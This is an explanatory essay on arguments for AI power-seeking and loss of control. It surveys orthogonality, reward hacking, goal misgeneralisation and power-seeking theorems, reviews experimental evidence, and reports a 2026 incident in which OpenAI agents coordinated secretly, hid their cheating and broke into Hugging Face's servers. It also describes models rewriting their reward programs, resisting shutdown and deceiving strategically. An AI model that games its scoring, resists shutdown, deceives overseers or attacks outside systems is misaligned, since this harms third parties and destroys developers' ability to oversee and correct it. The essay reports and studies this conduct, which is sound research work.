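Another reply to the second premise is that checking work is easier than producing it. The seventeenth-century mathematician Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime. Almost a century later, Leonhard Euler found that it equals 641 times 6,700,417, which anyone can confirm with a pencil in a few minutes. People could control a much more capable system if all its work came with evidence this easy to check.

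The advantage disappears when a reviewer has to confirm that something is absent. To confirm that a large program contains no hidden weakness, the reviewer has to rule out every place where one could be, while a system that planted one needs only a single place. Developers can recover some of the advantage by having a second AI search for flaws, since a person can often confirm a flaw once the AI has pointed to it. If the second AI finds nothing, though, the reviewer has learned much less, especially if both systems had similar training and miss the same kinds of flaws.

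## Why an AI might pursue unintended aims and seek power

The third premise of the argument is that some advanced AI systems will have aims that nobody intended, and that most such aims would give a system reason to gain power. These are separate claims, and either could be true without the other. For example, a system with an unintended aim might only write longer answers than anyone wants. A system might also gather money and computing power to achieve exactly the aim its makers chose.

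### Whether a superintelligence would know better

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after the geometric term for axes at right angles, where a position on one axis does not fix the position on the other. The thesis answers an objection people often make to the paper-clip story, that anything so intelligent would realise that paper clips are not worth a planet.

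Intelligence here means only skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A chess program that looked for the quickest way to lose would need much the same skill as one that tried to win. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system could plan brilliantly without grasping them, or have another desire strong enough to override that motivation.

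The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid would soon make itself so. More importantly, the thesis only concerns what is possible. It defeats the argument that a superintelligence must be benevolent, but it doesn't show which goals training is likely to produce. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that one might expect a system trained for a task to want to do that task, rather than any of the countless other things a mind could want.

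In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay than one with human-like values. That was reasonable when people imagined programmers writing the goal down. The argument fits language models badly because they learn from human writing, so a developer today would have to work hard to produce one whose only goal was counting sand.

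### How training can produce the wrong aim

Training makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well, without checking why the model behaved that way. An unintended aim can therefore arise even if everything works as designed. The score may not match what the developers want. Even if it does, the intended aim and a different one may lead to the same behaviour in every training situation.

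Reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task, comes from a faulty score. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts a case in which researchers rewarded an agent according to how few dry tomato plants it saw. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Suppose there are ten plants, and even a diligent agent sees two dry ones on average because plants dry out while it is busy elsewhere. That agent scores eight. With the bucket on, it sees none and scores ten. Training compares only the scores, so each time the agent happens to try the bucket, training strengthens the habit. Far more capable models do the same kind of thing when they pass METR's long programming tasks without doing the work.

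Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns an aim that matched the intended one only in training. In another of Thorstad's examples, researchers correctly rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys, but it came to value collecting keys as well. If each chest uses up one key and the training levels contain three keys and six chests, every key is useful, so an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves just like one that cares only about opening chests. In a level with six keys and three chests, the agent that cares only about chests picks up three keys and opens every chest. The other keeps gathering keys and neglects the chests, as the real agent did when keys were plentiful.

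Goal misgeneralisation is harder to fix than a faulty score, which a developer can change directly. The developer has to think of situations in which the intended aim and the learned one would lead to different behaviour, and then train the system on them. This is easy for keys and chests. But suppose developers want a system to do what is good for people, and it learns to do what people will approve of. These aims lead to different behaviour mainly when the system can fool people, and developers may not recognise those situations.

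### How wrong the aims would have to be

An AI that overvalues spare keys is far from a threat to humanity. Thorstad observes that a system which slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but would be no cause for worry. A catastrophe would require a much larger error. The system would have to give far too little weight to people losing power over their future, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed that loss. Thorstad finds no known case of goal misgeneralisation that comes close to an error this large, and notes that many involve very simple systems.

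The AI researcher Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligence that people ask to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model, and it refused on the ground that the point of curing cancer is to save lives. Thorstad argues, like the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, that language models understand ordinary instructions, including their unstated limits, so developers do not have to reduce human values to a formula.

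The main reason to think that current methods instil roughly the intended values is that a model has already learned from human writing what people care about. Later training only has to make the model act on what it has learned. That is a convincing answer to stories in which a superintelligence takes an order absurdly literally.

This argument is less convincing as an answer to reward hacking, because a reply to a hypothetical question is better evidence of a model's knowledge than of how it will act when a score depends on it. In the experiment by Owen and Bye, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was repeating runs to fish for a better result, and repeated them anyway. Developers also train today's agents with reinforcement learning on tasks marked by a program, which again relies on the kind of crude formula that language was supposed to replace. Current models seem to have roughly the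 intended aims in conversation, but to persist in taking shortcuts when their work is scored. Neither behaviour is close to the error that a catastrophe requires, so the risk depends largely on whether the gap between intended and actual aims grows as systems become more capable.

### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think this problem will grow disastrously. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book starts from the claim that training a system to succeed at difficult things also trains it to want things, where "wanting" involves no feelings. For example, the chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and sets traps, so it behaves as if it wants to win. Developers do not choose what a system wants, because its wants emerge from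 training.

Evolution is the book's main evidence about what such a process produces. Natural selection favours organisms that survive and reproduce, but it produced people who also like sugar, salt and fat, because those tastes kept their ancestors fed. Then people built supermarkets, and the same tastes led them to ice cream and Doritos, a large-scale case of goal misgeneralisation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that developers train to be helpful to end up with similarly odd tastes, which match helpfulness in training but depart from it once the system has new options. They expect people to be of little use to an AI satisfying those tastes as efficiently as possible. MIRI likewise considers it "very likely" that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals.

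Kraus replies that nobody supervised evolution. No engineer could pause it, check its progress, set a clever test and make changes, and it did not have to produce useful, legal products. Evolution also worked only through genes, whereas training corrects a model's behaviour directly. The comparison shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce creatures that want another, but not how often this happens when someone is watching and trying to prevent it.

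Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can safely test an AI only while its failures are survivable, and that a system that could kill everyone is in a different situation from any they tested. They compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus asks why there should be a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study and systems so powerful that their failures would be irreversible. If abilities grow gradually, developers can try each safety method on a slightly stronger system and fix what goes wrong.

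Measurements from the past few years support Kraus on one point, since AI abilities have grown very fast but without an obvious sudden break. But a gradual rise in ability can still suddenly change what a system has reason to do. A burglar's skill may improve a little each year, but the first night a burglary would succeed is still a new situation. The main disagreement between the book and its reviewer is over how well safety methods would carry over when an AI reaches such a point, and neither offers evidence that settles it.

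Kraus thinks that perhaps the most important reason for optimism is that people could use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI good enough to solve the problem would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. The second objection is too sweeping, because people can check some kinds of progress. For example, they can plant a hidden aim in a model and see whether a new method finds it, though success with planted aims does not guarantee success with aims that develop naturally. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out a period when AI is capable enough to produce useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone.

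The book also tells a long story about Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training and whose makers do no real safety testing. Kraus found this implausible in 2025. In November 2026, Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. But the leading companies test their models much more than Sable's makers do, even if the tests have serious gaps.

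### Why different aims lead to the same means

The argument that an AI might seek power does not depend on how it came to have its aims. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate goals. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue an intermediate goal without having an urge to do so. For example, people with all sorts of aims fill in tax returns because it keeps them out of trouble.

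Bostrom lists five such intermediate goals. The first is survival, since an agent that still exists tomorrow can keep working towards its final goal. The second is to stop anyone from changing that final goal, since a paper-clip maker reprogrammed to make staples will make fewer paper clips. The other three are better reasoning, better technology and more resources, which help with nearly any final goal.

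Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an AI seeks. An agent that wants exactly 32 paper clips could make them in a minute, but it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly. If further checks use up nothing it values, it has a reason to keep checking and to keep acquiring resources to do so. But an agent that placed even a small value on leaving things alone would soon stop.

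Bostrom allows for many other exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve a particular copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. If rivals already hold all the resources, trying to take them may not be worthwhile. He also warns that good behaviour can end abruptly if it only serves another goal. An agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi will cooperate with people only as long as cooperation yields more digits.

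Philosophers still disagree about parts of the list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, while Gallow finds that goal preservation is the only item on the list that a formal analysis supports. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the whole argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Supporters usually take that meaning for granted.

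### A small example

Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Nobody knows what it values, so each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. An agent that pursues its favourite outcome will stay on in three cases out of four, even if it places no value on survival.

The imbalance grows with the number of outcomes. If staying on leaves nine outcomes open, the agent stays on nine times in ten, and if it leaves 99 open, the agent stays on 99 times in a hundred. Real situations have enormously many possible outcomes, and nearly all of them require the agent, or something with the same aim, to be running.

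Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this reasoning into theorems. They use a standard model of decision-making in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward ten steps away counts for about 90 percent of its value if γ is 0.99, and for about a thousandth if γ is 0.5. They define the power of a state *s* as

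POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there already. Power is how well the agent could do from its present position, averaged over all the reward functions it might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being switched off for good has a power of 1/2. A position from which the agent can reach and keep either of two outcomes has a power of 2/3, and one with three such outcomes has a power of 3/4.

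The theorems do not assume that values are spread evenly. They apply to any set of rewards and consider every way of assigning those rewards to outcomes. If the four outcomes in the example are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign those values. Staying on leads to the best outcome in 18 of them, and being switched off does in the other 6. Turner and colleagues proved that something similar holds in much larger environments. Roughly, if the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, at least as many assignments favour the first action as favour the second.

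In many environments this favors avoiding shutdown, because a switched-off agent cannot reach any other state. The paper uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going right is better under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. By contrast, an agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so a path gains no advantage from offering more options later.

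These first theorems cover only agents that choose perfectly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended them to decision-makers that someone could direct toward different outcomes by changing a setting. This much wider class includes any agent whose choices depend on the expected value of outcomes, even if it does not always pick the best one.

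### What the theorems leave out

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power means disempowering anyone else. They also note that shuffling the rewards at random ignores the important fact that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Thorstad bases an objection on that last point. A man might value helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would become a robber. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. This doesn't mean that he is likely to commit a crime, or that only luck has kept him honest, because his values did not come from a shuffle, and neither do a trained system's. The theorems count possible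 aims but don't describe how training selects among them.

The counting also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Thorstad imagines replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states that an agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland in the small example consists of nine different ways to count sheep, it contains nine of the twelve outcomes, so an agent with random values chooses to go there three times in four. If that result is real, developers can make AI safe by adding enough harmless states. It is more natural to say that a sensible agent would see the nine states as much the same and value them alike, but in that case the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

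Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), adds what he calls the wise fool problem. The argument requires agents clever enough to overcome all human opposition, but the theorems represent them with very simple models that leave no room for moral reasons. Even if power is useful for most aims, it doesn't follow that an agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

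Thorstad is right that the theorems do not describe trained systems. That removes one reason to expect such systems to seek power, but it does not show that they will be safe, because training itself could encourage power-seeking. Companies reward agents for finishing long tasks, which an agent cannot do if it stops early or lacks the necessary access. This could train agents to keep going, acquire access and get around obstacles, however many possible aims would favour seeking power. Companies also train models to accept correction, which pushes the other way, and theorems about random aims cannot determine which pressure is stronger.

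The appeal to moral understanding also has a gap. Confidence tricksters often understand other people's values very well, and the orthogonality thesis allows for a system that knows what is wrong but has no motivation to avoid it. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue for this, but insists that they cannot simply assume it.

### Instrumental divergence

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that the desires of a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, are drawn at random from all possible desires. Under this assumption, if Sia faces a single choice between two actions, with no further choices afterwards, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one action keeps it alive or brings in resources.

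This is consistent with the small example, in which the agent stays on three times in four only because it can then pick the best of the three remaining outcomes. If chance picked instead, the agent would have to compare the switched-off outcome with the average of the other three. With random values, that average is as likely to be worse as better.

Gallow does find three tendencies. Sia is more likely to keep its desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. When there are three or more options, Sia is more likely to pick one that leaves less to chance. An action with many possible results has a value close to average, because good and bad results offset each other, so it is less likely to be the best option or the worst. In one of Gallow's examples with three options, Sia has about a 38 percent chance of choosing the one that leaves least to chance, and about a 29 percent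 chance of choosing the one that leaves most.

These tendencies are weak, and they do not amount to a general preference for survival or resources. A new and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by surviving than by shutting itself down. Gallow also argues that getting power has drawbacks. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet most do not try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop new technology first. Some people reply that these drawbacks would be tiny for a superintelligence. But a drawback is whatever an agent would rather avoid, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires, and the argument was supposed to work without such assumptions.

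Gallow's results seriously weaken any argument that infers catastrophe from intelligence alone. They are less of a problem for someone who expects AI companies to build systems that make long series of choices, because the tendency to keep options open appears in such series.

### The claim that survives

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is true in the idea that they will. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for what happens. If one position offers everything that another does, and more in every direction, then any agent that cares at all about outcomes and maximises expected value will prefer it. This is close to true by definition, but it matters because it implies that such an agent will accept some risk to reach the better position.

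Most real choices are not like that, because they add some options and remove others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the remaining one at 0, while an agent that is hard to please values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. If each uses its position as well as it can, its expected value is:

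| | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the first position and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown aims will choose. In many situations, we need to know something about what an agent wants to tell which option it would find more empowering.

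The exception is an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly any agent would want such power, whether it is easy or hard to please. How much risk it would take depends on how much it stands to gain. Suppose an agent values being switched off at 0.5, its best outcome if it stays in control at 0.75, and a failed attempt to resist at 0. It should resist only if the chance of failure is below one in three. If it instead values being switched off at only 0.1 and success at 0.9, it should resist even at an 85 percent chance of failure.

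Tarsney expects the prediction that an AI will seek power to be much weaker in a world where many agents hold each other in check, because seeking power is then risky and rarely leads to absolute power. One agent's power also need not come at another's expense. If a group of friends would all happily accept anyone's choice of pizza, each of them has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

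An AI system would probably seek power over people if it pursued long-range aims, had a realistic chance of success, and gave too little weight to what people would lose. Its aims would not have to be random, only wrong in how much weight they gave to those losses. This claim is well supported, unlike the more general claim that intelligent agents seek power. It is also enough for the existential risk argument, which requires only that some systems behave this way.

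AI companies are building agents that work for days, but these agents do not necessarily meet the condition about long-range aims. An agent that spends three days repairing a program may aim only to make the tests pass, in which case it has nothing to gain from power afterwards. An agent that runs a company or a research programme is more likely to need aims without an end date. Whether training gives such agents enough regard for human control is an empirical question. Experiments on deception and self-preservation, along with incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, are better evidence about it than any calculation over random aims.

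## What losing control of AI means, and the evidence for it

Writers use "losing control" of AI to mean very different things, and which experiments and incidents count as evidence that it could happen depends on the meaning. Definitions from other industries offer little help. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that the phrase can refer to a skidding car, an aircraft off its flight path or a missing radioactive source.

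### Definitions in use

In the argument for existential risk, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This definition follows the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) replaces the last condition with one that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose AI agents spread through the world's computers and people could remove them only by shutting down most of the internet for a month. The older wording arguably excludes this case, because people would have a clear way to regain control, but the newer wording includes it.

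*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its advice on the difference between cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible". This matters because an emergency plan can restore control only in the first case. The paper points out that permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction. People might survive, perhaps indefinitely, in a dystopia or with no influence over what happens.

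The European Union's Code of Practice for AI companies defines loss of control much more broadly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives the Code's definition, which covers cases where people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Read literally, this includes an incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code also requires a significant effect on the European market.

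Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight, for example by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer oversee those decisions in practice. A bank might let an AI approve all its loans, then lose the staff who knew how to check them. The bank couldn't easily take the decisions back, even though the AI hadn't resisted anyone. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss, as do most experiments. Passive loss across a whole society is one route to gradual disempowerment.

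### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues tried to sort cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic damage. From these they derived three categories:

- **Deviation.** The AI does something unwanted, but the harm is small and easy to contain. Besides the deleted database, they give the example of an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
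- **Bounded loss of control.** The damage is great and containing it is difficult, but possible. In one scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow.
- **Strict loss of control.** The harm is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

Deviation becomes bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded losses, and the other four ended in extinction. The least severe would do about $30 billion of damage, so Stix and colleagues conclude that writers do not normally use "loss of control" for the kind of mishap that already happens.

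Economic damage is a poor measure of permanence. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of it for both severity and persistence, so their graph can't show a case where one is high and the other is low. An AI that ran indefinitely on hijacked computers and did little damage would be almost impossible to stop, but it would count only as a deviation. They also leave out disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain, although it is half of what the existential argument is about. Their categories are more useful for separating today's mishaps from disasters than for separating recoverable disasters from permanent ones. Even the first distinction can be difficult to make at the time, because people may not be able to tell that they have lost control until the damage appears.

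### Losing control without a machine gaining it

Most definitions of loss of control are about controlling the AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if a city's shops depend on an AI to order food and that AI fails, people may be unable to get enough to eat.

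Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working cycle of observing the situation, deciding what to do and acting. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of any system they use must not work against one another. AI could interfere with any of these. For example, it could flood officials with false reports, so that they make bad decisions while still formally in command.

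This definition is so broad that a flood or a strike could also cause loss of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such scenarios have long existed. They therefore ask who has lost control and at what level. A shop that can't get deliveries has lost control of something, but humanity has not. The definition still helps explain why switching off an AI might not be enough. Doing so would make the problem worse if nobody remembered how to supply the city without it.

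The definitions disagree about three simple cases:

| | An agent deletes one company's database | An AI locks staff out of hospitals and ports | People can no longer oversee the AI that makes most decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if read literally | Yes | Unclear |
| Bengio and colleagues | No | Yes, if recovery is extremely costly | Yes, as passive loss |
| Stix and colleagues | No, this is a deviation | Yes, as bounded loss | Left out |
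| Chin and colleagues | Yes, at a low level | Yes | Yes, if people can't set or reach their goals |

### Control without alignment, and alignment without control

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers intend, and under their control if they can direct, correct or stop it. An AI bookkeeper that would steal from its employer if it could is misaligned, but it is still under control if a person has to sign every payment and can switch it off. If an aligned AI is flying a space probe and the probe's radio receiver fails, its makers lose control of it because they can no longer give it new instructions, even though it carries on surveying asteroids as they wanted.

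The space probe is an unusual case because its makers lost control through broken equipment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, argue that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, presumably because developers want to be able to correct it. Stix and colleagues, however, expect that malfunctions might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment. Whether a system is under control also depends on who is supposed to control it, since a model that refuses a user's request may be doing what its developer trained it to do.

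Restrictions like the bookkeeper's give developers a second line of defence if alignment fails. People disagree about whether restrictions can contain a system much more capable than those who designed them, and the evidence so far comes from less capable systems.

### What the experiments show

Uuk and colleagues provide the most systematic assessment of that evidence. They studied active loss of control to AI that seeks power without anyone intending it to. They identified eight properties that would contribute to this, based on earlier writing about how it could happen. They then graded 19 studies of whether AI systems have these properties. Some studies covered more than one property, so they made 25 assessments in all.

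Each assessment considered three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a study measures the property it claims to measure. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. Three of the researchers separately rated each kind as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided.

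In one of the studies, researchers put 16 leading models in invented crises where they faced shutdown, and found self-preserving behaviour. But the scenarios made harmful action the only way for a model to achieve its goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. Some reasoned about their value to the organisation, not their own survival. The study was therefore rated "proceed with caution" for all three kinds of validity as evidence of self-preservation.

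A single mark of "insufficient" made an assessment "speculative", whether or not the study found the property. When most of the marks were "proceed with caution", the assessment was "weakly plausible" if the study found the property and "weakly implausible" if it didn't. At least two marks of "reasonable" would make it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Uuk and colleagues then combined the assessments for each property and checked how stricter or more lenient marking would change the verdicts.

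| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter marking | More lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without step-by-step direction | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning an aim that matches the intended one only in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
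| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well without doing the task | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
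| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". Strategic deception has the broadest support and is the only property that stays at least weakly plausible under stricter marking. But in most of the studies, researchers told or strongly encouraged the model to pursue a goal that made deception useful, so those studies don't show that a model would deceive people without such encouragement.

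The evidence on reward hacking is narrower. In one experiment, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. The models sometimes then rewrote the program that calculated their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1 percent of the time, but further training did not eliminate it. On autonomous replication, one study suggested that models could copy themselves and another suggested that they fell short, so Uuk and colleagues could not favour either conclusion.

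### The finding against situational awareness

Situational awareness is the only property that the evidence counted against. Three assessments found against it and three found in favour, though one of the favourable ones was only speculative. The best-designed study in the collection found that models failed tests of situational awareness, and this was the only one of the 25 assessments to reach a "highly" verdict. The favourable studies share a weakness because a model may recognise a published test from memory if the test was in its training text, and this would not show that the model understands its own situation.

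Bengio and colleagues seem to contradict this when they write that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Part of the difference is that they could draw on newer models. Uuk and colleagues also require more than recognising a test. They want evidence that a model knows what it is and can reason about its position. For safety testing, recognition may be enough to cause trouble, because a model that behaves well only when it remembers a test will mislead its developers just as badly as one that works out that it is being tested.

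### Why "weakly plausible" is not a probability

Uuk and colleagues use plausibility to grade the strength and direction of the evidence. "Weakly plausible" means that there is some evidence of the dangerous properties, but it has serious limitations. Those limitations don't make the properties improbable, just as a blurred photograph of a suspect near a crime scene doesn't mean that the suspect is probably innocent. The phrase can't be converted into a probability such as 5 or 20 percent.

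The overall verdict is also a summary of the separate findings, not a calculation from them. Nobody has a tested model of how the eight properties combine. Deception, for example, might be harmless in a system that can't plan but much more dangerous in one that can also copy itself. Studying each property on its own could therefore overstate or understate the risk.

The grading system makes a middling verdict likely. The researchers gave "proceed with caution" in 79 percent of their individual ratings, and a majority of such marks automatically produces a "weakly" verdict. All three agreed on 60 percent of the 75 final marks, and two of them agreed on nearly all the rest. The evidence may also be weaker than it looks, because the researchers preferred influential papers. That may have favoured alarming results, since a study that finds nothing tends to attract less attention.

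Other limitations mean the risk could be greater than the evidence suggests. No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity, and for some properties perhaps none responsibly could be. For example, researchers could only find out whether a model can survive on strangers' computers by letting it try. The studies also cover only models up to mid-2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since. Uuk and colleagues warn that weak evidence about earlier systems puts no upper limit on what later ones might do.

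### The Hugging Face break-in

Evidence from outside the laboratory came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, about 1,200 of them made contact, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers.

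The apparent purpose was to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents obtained limited private data and login credentials from Hugging Face, and also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. The company says the events did not affect its products or its customers' data. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

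OpenAI stopped the test runs after it noticed the incident, so this was not loss of control in the sense used by the International AI Safety Report. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models, at what it called significant cost. The incident probably falls into the "deviation" category of Stix and colleagues, since the known damage was small. But it clearly qualifies as loss of control under a literal reading of the EU's definition, because OpenAI failed to direct its agents reliably.

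For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident. They covered only part of it and had to rely heavily on AI to read the records. Axios reports that the AI sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong.

### A warning or a badly run test

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was surprised by how well the agents cooperated. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and carried on. Only a handful considered telling OpenAI, and none did. Agents also worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate.

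Cotra thought the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacking of six months earlier to a full takeover. She forecast that in another six months the best agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, but she did not predict a takeover in that time. In September, Amodei warned about a swarm of agents that could take over the internet, a similar danger on a much larger scale.

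Cotra's forecast assumes that agents will become more ambitious as well as more capable. In July the agents mainly tried to fool an automatic scoring program. To keep an operation hidden for months, they would have to deceive people who were looking for it. The same skills might work for both, but the incident doesn't show that the agents had any aim beyond the test.

A less alarming reading is that the break-in happened mostly because of how OpenAI ran the test. To find out what its models could do, the company had left out many of the safeguards it uses in products. It later estimated that using the normal ChatGPT setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test. OpenAI also wasn't running its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It believes the current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day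 before the break-in.

The test also gave agents a strong reason to cheat. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Many agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

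The faulty test gave the agents a reason to cheat, and OpenAI didn't stop them in time because safeguards were missing. The incident is still a warning, because neither failure explains why so many agents were willing to attack another company. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, so training probably helped to produce the behaviour. Some agents, however, called the attack unethical and withdrew, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

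People also failed to act on what they saw. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents communicating and gaining internet access in late May, but the people handling a related problem in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That motive is reassuring, but the agents still gathered access and credentials to get a test score, which is the kind of behaviour that instrumental convergence would predict.

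### Other published cases

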